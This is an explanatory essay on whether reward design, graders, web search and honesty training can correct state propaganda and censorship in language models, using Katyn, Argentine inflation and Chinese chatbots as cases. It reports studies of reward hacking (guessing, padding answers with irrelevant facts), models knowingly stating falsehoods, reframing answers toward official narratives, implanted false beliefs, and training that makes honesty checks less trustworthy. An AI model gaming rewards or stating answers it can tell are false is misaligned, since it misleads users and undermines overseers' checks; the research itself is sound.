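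Ren and colleagues tested the opposite approach, scoring a refusal the same as a wrong answer. After training, the model answered 78.7% of SimpleQA questions wrong, about as many as before. It had learned to guess, because a guess could raise its score but never lower it.

Checking the reasoning alone did not reduce wrong answers. When Ren and colleagues rewarded only the format and the supported facts in the reasoning, 80.7% of the SimpleQA answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% when they rewarded only the format, a difference of 20 questions out of 300. The large drop in errors came when they added the reward for final answers. A developer who wants to correct the claim a model states should therefore grade that claim as well as the reasoning before it.

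#### True statements that don't answer the question

Models also learned to earn the reward with irrelevant facts. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked an early version "Who is Leon Wildes?", it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding support and detail without relevance raised the share of supported claims to 74.5%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 36.9% of comparisons. Adding the relevance term and dropping the detail term raised the preference rate to 54.4%.

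A model could answer a question about Katyn in the same way, with accurate facts about the geography of Smolensk. It would get a good support score without addressing the official claim. The reward needs to penalize irrelevant answers as well as false ones.

### Mistakes in the grader

Graders make mistakes even with good documents. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a grader by two error rates. Let a be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. On average, a correct answer then earns

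(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

more than a wrong one. If both rates are 10%, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and training still favors the truth. For questions about who committed the Katyn massacre, a grader that uses the Soviet encyclopedia has a = b = 1. The difference is −1, so training favors the falsehood with full strength.

Cai and colleagues show how to correct the rewards for known error rates, but using an average rate would not solve this problem. If the encyclopedia were wrong about 1% of questions and right about the rest, both overall error rates would be 1%. The correction would divide every difference in reward by 0.98, so the difference for Katyn would still have the wrong sign. To fix that, developers would have to know which subjects the encyclopedia falsifies.

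A grader may also rely on its own memory instead of the documents. *FARCA* (2026) tests for this by removing the most relevant evidence and measuring how much the verdict's score changes. If a grader still rejects "the NKVD shot the prisoners" after the relevant page is removed, the verdict probably didn't depend on that page, and FARCA gives it less weight. However, a verdict that depends entirely on the Soviet encyclopedia would pass the test.

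Some methods use no documents during reinforcement learning. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards claims that probably fall within the original model's reliable knowledge. This can discourage fabrication, but a model that had firmly learned the Soviet account would probably earn a reward for repeating it.

The choice of documents can favor the official account before grading begins. To save time, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected pages for each training question in advance. They searched Google using a reference answer from a collection of chatbot conversations, so a reference answer that blamed the Germans would tend to find pages that did the same. The researchers also dropped questions with fewer than three pages, which would remove some of the subjects that censors had nearly erased.

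### What searches return

If a grader searches the open web, its judgments depend on the pages it finds. Several organisations have tested whether chatbots repeat state propaganda, and some of these tests show which pages the chatbots used. The tests measure answers rather than training rewards, but a grader searching the same web would find many of the same pages.

#### Russian websites

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on Pravda, a network of websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, they found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. The test used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder.

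*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes this picture. It put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims and 8% linked to Pravda sites. The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

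The study argues that a lack of good sources explains the Pravda links better than deliberate manipulation does. All but a few of the 34 links came in response to very specific prompts about details that mainstream media had not covered, a gap researchers call a data void. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it targets them. The study also covers few subjects, since its 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, each put to the chatbots 32 times.

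Of two newer studies, one found a lower rate than NewsGuard's and the other found higher rates. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* adds that 16.6% of answers used the material in a way that could help spread it, while 52% rejected or refuted the claims. OpenAI objected that its tested model was retired and had been available only to developers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage and found much higher rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

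| Test | Questions | Size | Repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, some broad and some very specific | 416 answers, 4 chatbots | 5% |
| Demos | 50 narratives from one sanctioned outlet | InternetUA: 3,000 answers, 5 models | 17% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 33% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 256 answers, 2 models | About 70% |

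These percentages estimate different things, because GDI counts contested claims as well as false ones and the tests used different models. But the choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. The researchers selected questions about known propaganda, so none of the figures shows how often an ordinary user would encounter propaganda.

Narrow questions matter most for a grader because it splits an answer into single claims and searches for each one. These searches are specific, much like the prompts that led chatbots to Pravda sites. A search for "Katyn massacre" would find court judgments and encyclopedias, but a search for an invented detail about one laboratory in Ukraine might find only the website where it originated. A grader that looks for support would then mark the detail as correct.

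#### Chinese chatbots

Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread between January and July 2025. One claim was that Taiwan's president held a Chinese identity card. In English, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 40% of answers, gave no real answer in 20% and corrected it in 40%. In Mandarin, the figures were 42%, 25% and 33%. The 60% in the title therefore combines repeated falsehoods with non-answers.

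Ten claims are too few to estimate a general error rate, and NewsGuard chose them because they were false and favorable to China. Its comparison with Western chatbots used only two of the ten. NewsGuard explains that it wrote some prompts as if the claim were true, or as a user with bad intentions might write them, so a chatbot may repeat a claim because it is going along with the user rather than because it relied on a bad source.

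The audit also describes "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim. The claim involves a dispute about sovereignty as well as facts, so no search result can settle it the way a record could settle whether the president has an identity card.

Lin and Blachez (2026) report a larger comparison in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to correct false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The test again used ten claims, but this time both groups faced the same ones, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). NewsGuard attributes the gap mainly to refusals by the Chinese chatbots. If so, the two groups may have repeated falsehoods at fairly similar rates, and a grader that accepts "I don't know" would have done little to close the gap.

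Neither audit shows how much the chatbots' answers depended on search. Many of the 2025 claims were about events too recent to be in a model's training data, so the chatbots may have found the official version online. They may also have accepted the question's premise or followed their developers' rules.

### Searching a censored web

Censorship can limit what a search returns. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, explains that most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, where the law suppresses material that contradicts official accounts. A Russian search on a sensitive subject is therefore likely to find one viewpoint, even if many people wrote the pages. The model's developers filtered Russian text by subject for this reason. A grader that searched in Russian could mistake the effect of censorship for a consensus.

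Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that Alice, the assistant of the Russian search company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian-language answers. The result fits this concern, but its cause could be the search results, the training corpus or Yandex's own rules.

China also requires search companies to remove banned material. A search there about a massacre may return only official accounts, which make a true claim about it look contradicted, or nothing at all, which makes the claim look unsupported. A grader that looks only for contradictions would not penalize an unsupported claim.

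*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 subjects. Questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same refusals and official answers as questions in Mandarin. If search results were the main cause of the official answers, there should be fewer of them in other languages, because the search would probably find more foreign pages. The similarity suggests that the cause is rules set by developers, or a search that uses the same restricted pages in every language. Kimi K2 Thinking is an exception, as it followed the official line much less in English.

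### When a document contradicts what the model learned

A retrieved document corrects an answer only if the model gives it enough weight. In probability theory, a careful reader starts with the odds of one account over another, based on what they already know. They then multiply those odds by how many times more likely the document is if the first account is true than if the second is.

Suppose a model's training corpus has led it to put the odds that the Germans shot the prisoners at 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. It then reads a court judgment that names the NKVD. If such a judgment is ten times as likely if the NKVD was guilty than if the Germans were, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, and the model should still put the probability that the Germans did it at 66%. A second, equally strong and independent document would lower this to 16%, but a reprint of the first should leave it at 66%.

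Real models don't necessarily follow this rule. Slocum and colleagues cite research in which models favor frequent claims and trustworthy-looking sources. Such models could count ten reprints as ten pieces of evidence and give an official website more weight than an émigré's memoir.

Models also don't repeat everything they retrieve. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only 4 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites used them to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 warned that the claims were unverified or connected them with disinformation. The rest presented the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports". The chatbots may have rejected the claims because of what they learned in training or because they had also retrieved better pages.

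The same resistance would be harmful in a model that had learned the falsehood. It might call the Politburo's order unverified because the order contradicted thousands of schoolbooks. To measure this, researchers could ask one model about Katyn with search off, then show it the Soviet account, the archive, or both. The answers without documents would show what the model had learned, and the changes would show how much weight it gave each source. An ordinary audit of a chatbot with search on can't separate what the model learned from how it weighs sources.

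Graders face the same conflict because they are usually language models too. A grader that learned the official account could read the Politburo's order and still reject the claim that "the NKVD shot the prisoners". Li and Ng's reward for agreement with reference documents and the methods described here rely on the grader to follow the evidence.

### Independent sources

Documents help most when they have separate origins. If many sites copy one channel, a grader that retrieves them has found only one source, so the number of pages is a poor guide. The Pravda network is an example. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it has about 150 sites but produces no original content, and collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Centrum.cz reports that the German broadcaster NDR traced 80% of the sources on the network's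 German site to Telegram channels.

A grader could detect some copies by grouping search results that share wording, the method Waight and colleagues used to trace state articles. This would miss paraphrases, translations, and differently worded texts that rely on a common source. For example, to the extent that the American and British governments relied on the same informants, their claims about Iraq's weapons came from one source, though they look like agreement between two.

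Separate authors aren't enough to make documents independent if the same authority can punish all of them. In Argentina, an economist who repeated the official inflation rate out of fear added no evidence for it. A source supports a claim only if it would have reported something different had the claim been false. Cavallo's online supermarket prices meet this condition because the shop set them to sell food and the statistics office had no part in collecting them. A grader that used these prices would have supported Chile's official inflation rate and rejected Argentina's.

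For Katyn, the Soviet prosecutor's charge at Nuremberg and a schoolbook that repeated the 1944 commission's findings would count as one origin. The 1943 forensic examination had a separate origin, though not a neutral one. Gorbachev's documents came from the Soviet state, but they are strong evidence because that state had strong reasons not to release them. A grader that rejected all government sources would discard some of the best evidence against the Soviet account.

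A developer could therefore group documents by origin, count each group once, and reward a disputed claim only if at least two groups that no single government controls support it. If the evidence fell short, the grader would neither reward nor penalize the claim. If it could search only Soviet publications, this grader would stop rewarding "the Germans shot the prisoners", but it would have no evidence to reward the true answer.

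## If a model learns the truth, will it say so?

A model that has learned the truth may still not say it, because training can reward a false answer or a refusal. Some Chinese models give false answers about censored subjects but can then identify those answers as false. Scoring a model's forecasts and purchases against real events can therefore correct the information it relies on to make them without changing what it tells users. To change its answers, developers would have to reward truthful ones, and they may have legal reasons not to.

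### Models that recognize their own false answers

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about 12 subjects that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The researchers compared the answers with more than 1,500 reference facts. The models often refused or stated falsehoods, but they also gave some correct answers.

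An occasional correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right. The researchers therefore showed each model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Both models told true answers from false ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship. The wording of the request affected the results. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, it reported an inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

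A model's verdict on an answer is still something the model says, so the researchers also examined the models' internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on statements unrelated to Chinese politics. The probe could also detect false answers about the censored subjects. It did nearly as well as the model's own verdicts for the smaller model, but worse for the larger one. The models therefore seem to carry some information about whether their statements on these subjects are true.

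The error rates do not show how often Qwen3 is wrong about Chinese politics in general, because the researchers started with 960 questions and kept only those on which the larger model was least accurate. The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that set the standard for judging answers, and another American model checked them. So a falsehood that American models share could have passed as a fact. Casademunt and colleagues also left out answers with mixed accuracy scores when they tested the verdicts, which made the task easier. These choices matter less for Tiananmen, where the main events are well documented, than they would for a disputed claim.

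Turning on written reasoning did not significantly change the Qwen3 models' honesty. Three larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, reasoned before they answered and still scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on the same questions. These results count against the hope that a habit of checking learned from mathematics would carry over to political claims. The Qwen3 models could recognize a falsehood when asked to look for one, but did not use that ability while answering.

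### Answers without reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 often gives a stock answer without reasoning about the political claim at all. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored every answer on 66 of those subjects. It censored a smaller share, two-thirds, of its answers about the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that led to a famine.

The researchers also translated their original set of censored English questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. When they got R1 to reason about the English questions, about 2% of its responses were still refusals or stock answers.

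Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller model in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The model skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals, but only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals. The others included short replies to harmless questions and longer answers that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

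Rager and colleagues tested whether skipping the reasoning caused the refusals by making the model skip it on 100 harmless questions. The model refused only three, although its internal scores shifted towards refusal. Skipped reasoning is therefore mainly a sign that the model is repeating a memorized response, and only a small part of why it refuses.

Naseh and colleagues had found that the same smaller model censored only 0.15% of their questions. The two results are compatible because Rager and colleagues searched for subjects the model refused to discuss, rather than measuring how often it refused questions from a fixed set.

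R1 sometimes reasons about a sensitive subject and then leaves the sensitive part out of its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) took the 99 subjects with the largest number of censored articles in a Chinese archive and counted keywords from the question in R1's reasoning and in its final answers. On nearly every subject, the reasoning contained more of these keywords than the answers did. Part of the gap may exist only because the reasoning is often longer than the answer.

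Rewarding official answers could train a model to skip its reasoning. Reasoning about Tiananmen may lead it to an answer that loses the reward, and a memorized reply avoids that risk. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies had access to DeepSeek's political training data.

### From refusal to reframing

When a model refuses to answer, the user can at least see that something is missing. Newer Chinese models may be replacing refusals with fluent answers that promote the official account. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can read images as well as text, seven of them Chinese. Most of the tests involved describing pictures of politically sensitive subjects. In one answer, a model called a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing a "military parade".

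Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged all 21,708 responses. It recorded refusals separately from state-aligned framing, which means that an answer advances the government's narrative about the subject. The results for four generations of Alibaba's models were:

| Model, oldest first | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
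| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

These models all come from one company's series and differ in more than their political training. The later ones are slightly larger, and the newest has a different architecture. Typical answers are also about four times as long in the last generation as in the first, which gives more opportunity for framing of any kind. In a sample of 200 responses, the judge flagged fewer than half of the cases that at least two of three human experts had marked as state-aligned, so the true rates may be higher. The experts often disagreed about framing.

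An answer can promote the official narrative with accurate facts, but state-aligned framing and falsehood often went together. Among answers that failed the accuracy test, 57.0% of the state-aligned ones invented or relabeled facts, compared with 12.9% of the others. Most of the others only left facts out.

All nine models, including the two from outside China, used state-aligned framing more often in Chinese (16.0% overall) than in English (5.9%). The framing was more common when the researchers named a subject in words (36.5%) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%), which suggests it comes largely from what the models learned from text.

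Unlike a refusal, a reframed answer contains a claim, such as "military parade", that a grader can check and penalize during training. But the grader has to look at the claim itself. Yang and colleagues found that a search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of state-aligned answers. A developer who measured censorship by counting refusals would have concluded that it roughly halved between the first generation and the last.

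*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between what models can distinguish and how they respond. The study tested ten models on political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models refused requests about China more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. They also refused more often to help people organize than to help them express opinions, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The models could tell criticism from organizing, yet they refused some requests of both kinds. In Chinese, they tended to deflect requests instead of refusing them.

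### When the model relies on the falsehood

The Qwen3 models apparently had the truth available but did not state it. A model can also accept a falsehood so thoroughly that it uses the falsehood in its work and defends it in argument. Asking such a model to be honest doesn't help, because its honest answer would be false.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on artificial documents supporting false claims. They then told the models that someone had just taught them something false and asked them to answer from first principles. The models kept to the false claims almost as often as before. Models that had only received a persuasive instruction to accept a claim also used it in related tasks, but they often gave it up when challenged. Those models had asserted the claim without much change in what they treated as true.

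More reasoning didn't help the trained models either. Slocum and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B six false claims, one at a time, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. No way of extending the reasoning consistently reduced its reliance on the claims. In one case, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F acknowledged in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice, but still settled on 450°F. Models rarely reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning.

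Most of the false claims that failed to take hold contradicted too much of what the model had already learned. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law learned the false law without giving up the correct one. It used the false law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Probes of the models' internal activity showed a similar pattern. A standard probe for truth classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted, could still pick out most of the false ones. It failed on the most plausible ones, reports of recent events, including every false report dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. Even where the stricter probe succeeded, it may have detected the style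 of the artificial documents rather than the model's disbelief.

The Soviet account of Katyn is similarly plausible. A model that learned it from a closed corpus would probably defend it when questioned, and its internal activity might give no sign that anything was wrong.

Implanting a falsehood this deeply can damage a model in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared models trained on documents about a single false claim with a model trained to accept whatever claim appeared under a label in its prompt. The models trained on a single claim defended it better under pressure. But they lost more of their ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, even though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

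A model can also endorse a belief in every interview without that belief guiding what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (earning a task's score without doing the task) as acceptable. The model then endorsed this view when questioned and defended it in debate. Learning to reward hack makes models misbehave in other ways when they associate it with bad conduct, and the researchers hoped the new belief would prevent this. But after they trained the model on coding tasks that it could cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its average scores on tests of misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

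Similar documents did shape later learning when they linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not previously connected with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more reliably than override one. Their experiment concerned an attitude rather than a historical fact, so it applies only loosely to official claims. It is still a reason for caution about correcting a model by adding documents to its training. After such training, a model that had first learned the Soviet account might name the NKVD in every interview while the Soviet account continued to affect what it learned next.

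### The cost of keeping two accounts

An agent that has learned the real inflation rate from its purchases can still state the official one if the final stage of post-training rewards that answer. Whether it would do so in practice depends partly on how hard it is to keep track of the real rate while stating the official one.

There is evidence that models do not always keep two accounts separate. The Qwen3 models sometimes gave the true answer, and R1's reasoning mentioned subjects that its answers left out. Keeping the accounts separate can also affect unrelated tasks. When Naseh and colleagues added R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a small Qwen model's training data, the model also began to censor other political subjects. It answered some biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first.

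But making a model censor its answers appears to take little effort and do little harm to its other abilities. The small Qwen model remained about as good at mathematics. In a further test, ten examples of the same refusal were enough to make it censor 98.5% of its answers about Taiwan. Many models also give different accounts of China in different languages, as CAISI found with Kimi K2 Thinking.

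A person who lies has to remember what they told each listener, because listeners can talk to each other. A model usually faces less of this pressure in training, because each attempt is scored separately.

A high cost would not guarantee that the truth survived, either. Suppose training scores one household budget and one question about inflation. A budget based on the real 20% earns 1, and a budget based on 8% earns 0.9 because it buys only 90% of the food. The question earns v for the official "8%" and nothing for "20%". Let c be the cost of using two different figures, for example because the model sometimes mixes them up. The total rewards are then:

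- 1 for using 20% in both tasks;
- 1 + v − c for planning with 20% and answering "8%";
- 0.9 + v for using 8% in both tasks.

If the official answer earns v = 1, the totals are as follows:

| Figure used to plan | Figure stated | Total if c = 0.02 | Total if c = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.98 | 1.70 |
| 8% | 8% | 1.90 | 1.90 |

When the penalty c for using two different figures is small, the model does best by planning with the truth and stating the falsehood. When the penalty is large, it does best by using the falsehood for both. Using the truth for both is best only if v is smaller than both c and the 0.1 gain from an accurate budget. Penalizing inconsistency while still rewarding the official answer could therefore make the model's plans worse without improving its answers.

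If the final stage contains no budgeting tasks, nothing in it rewards the model for keeping the accurate figure. The figure might survive if training on short answers about inflation barely changes the weights used for planning. It might also fade, and developers would notice only if they retested the model's plans afterwards.

### Rewards for truthful answers

To correct what a model asserts, a reward has to score the assertion itself. In the example above, developers would give the reward v for "20%" instead of "8%", using an answer key that the statistics office does not control. The accurate budget and the accurate answer would then each earn more reward than the inaccurate alternative, and any penalty for inconsistency would favor using the true figure for both.

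The reward would also have to account for the ways models avoid a claim. Developers would need to ask about the claim in several languages, reward a refusal less than a correct answer, and check each claim in reframed answers.

Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a good enough lie detector could replace the answer key in training for honesty. Because the Qwen3 models could often identify their own false answers, a developer could lower the reward whenever a model's own check marked its answer as false. The reward would not depend on a government's answers, and the developer would not need to know in advance which subjects were censored.

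There is some evidence that general honesty training carries over to censored subjects. After honesty training on data that contained nothing about those subjects, the smaller Qwen3 model supplied 73% of the reference facts over ten answers to each question, up from 26%. But none of the methods the researchers tried removed false answers completely.

A reward based on a model's own check works only if the check is accurate. If a model had accepted the Soviet account of Katyn, its check would mark "the Germans" as true and "the NKVD" as false, so the reward would strengthen the falsehood. Outcome feedback and rewards for honesty therefore complement each other. For Argentina, feedback from purchases and forecasts could correct the inflation rate the model relies on, and a reward for honesty could then make its answers match the corrected rate. For Katyn, the correction would have to come from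 documents.

Training a model against a check can also make the check less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using the false claims in its prompt without mentioning where they came from. The model then mentioned the source less often, but the researchers warn that their measure of belief became harder to trust because they had trained the model to do well on it. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing its own honesty check might learn to approve its false answers instead of correcting them. Using a separate, unchanging copy of the model as the checker would prevent this, although the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy accepts.

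#### Who would want the reward?

Chinese developers have strong reasons to reward something other than telling the truth. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites press reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can turn lists like these into post-training rewards with ordinary methods. Liu and colleagues add that a company risks punishment for allowing too much but not for blocking too much, so it has reason to suppress even accurate statements that the state might tolerate.

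Developers outside China have more freedom to reward accurate answers about it, but they face political pressure too. Ball and Hackemann list attempts by governments in Russia, Iran, Vietnam and other countries to align models with their politics. They also describe pressure from the Trump administration on American companies, and cite Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model Grok. Their position paper collects examples, so it doesn't establish how much these efforts changed the models' factual claims. But a company is most exposed to the government of the country where it operates, so it is least likely to reward answers that contradict that government's claims. To train a model to report inflation accurately, an Argentine developer in 2011 would have had to reward the private estimates that its own government was trying to suppress.

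Customers might want developers to reward true answers when false ones cost them money. A bank that lends in Buenos Aires needs to know the real inflation rate, but it would be satisfied with a model that used that rate in the bank's planning and gave everyone else the official figure. Readers who want to know who shot the prisoners at Katyn can't show a developer a similar financial loss.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can supply the reward themselves, as Perplexity tried to do with its uncensored version of R1. Their corrections may be fragile. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model from the same project answered questions about Tiananmen at full precision, but refused them when its weights were compressed to 8 bits to save computing power. Perplexity had been serving a compressed version to its customers and fixed the problem by April 2025.
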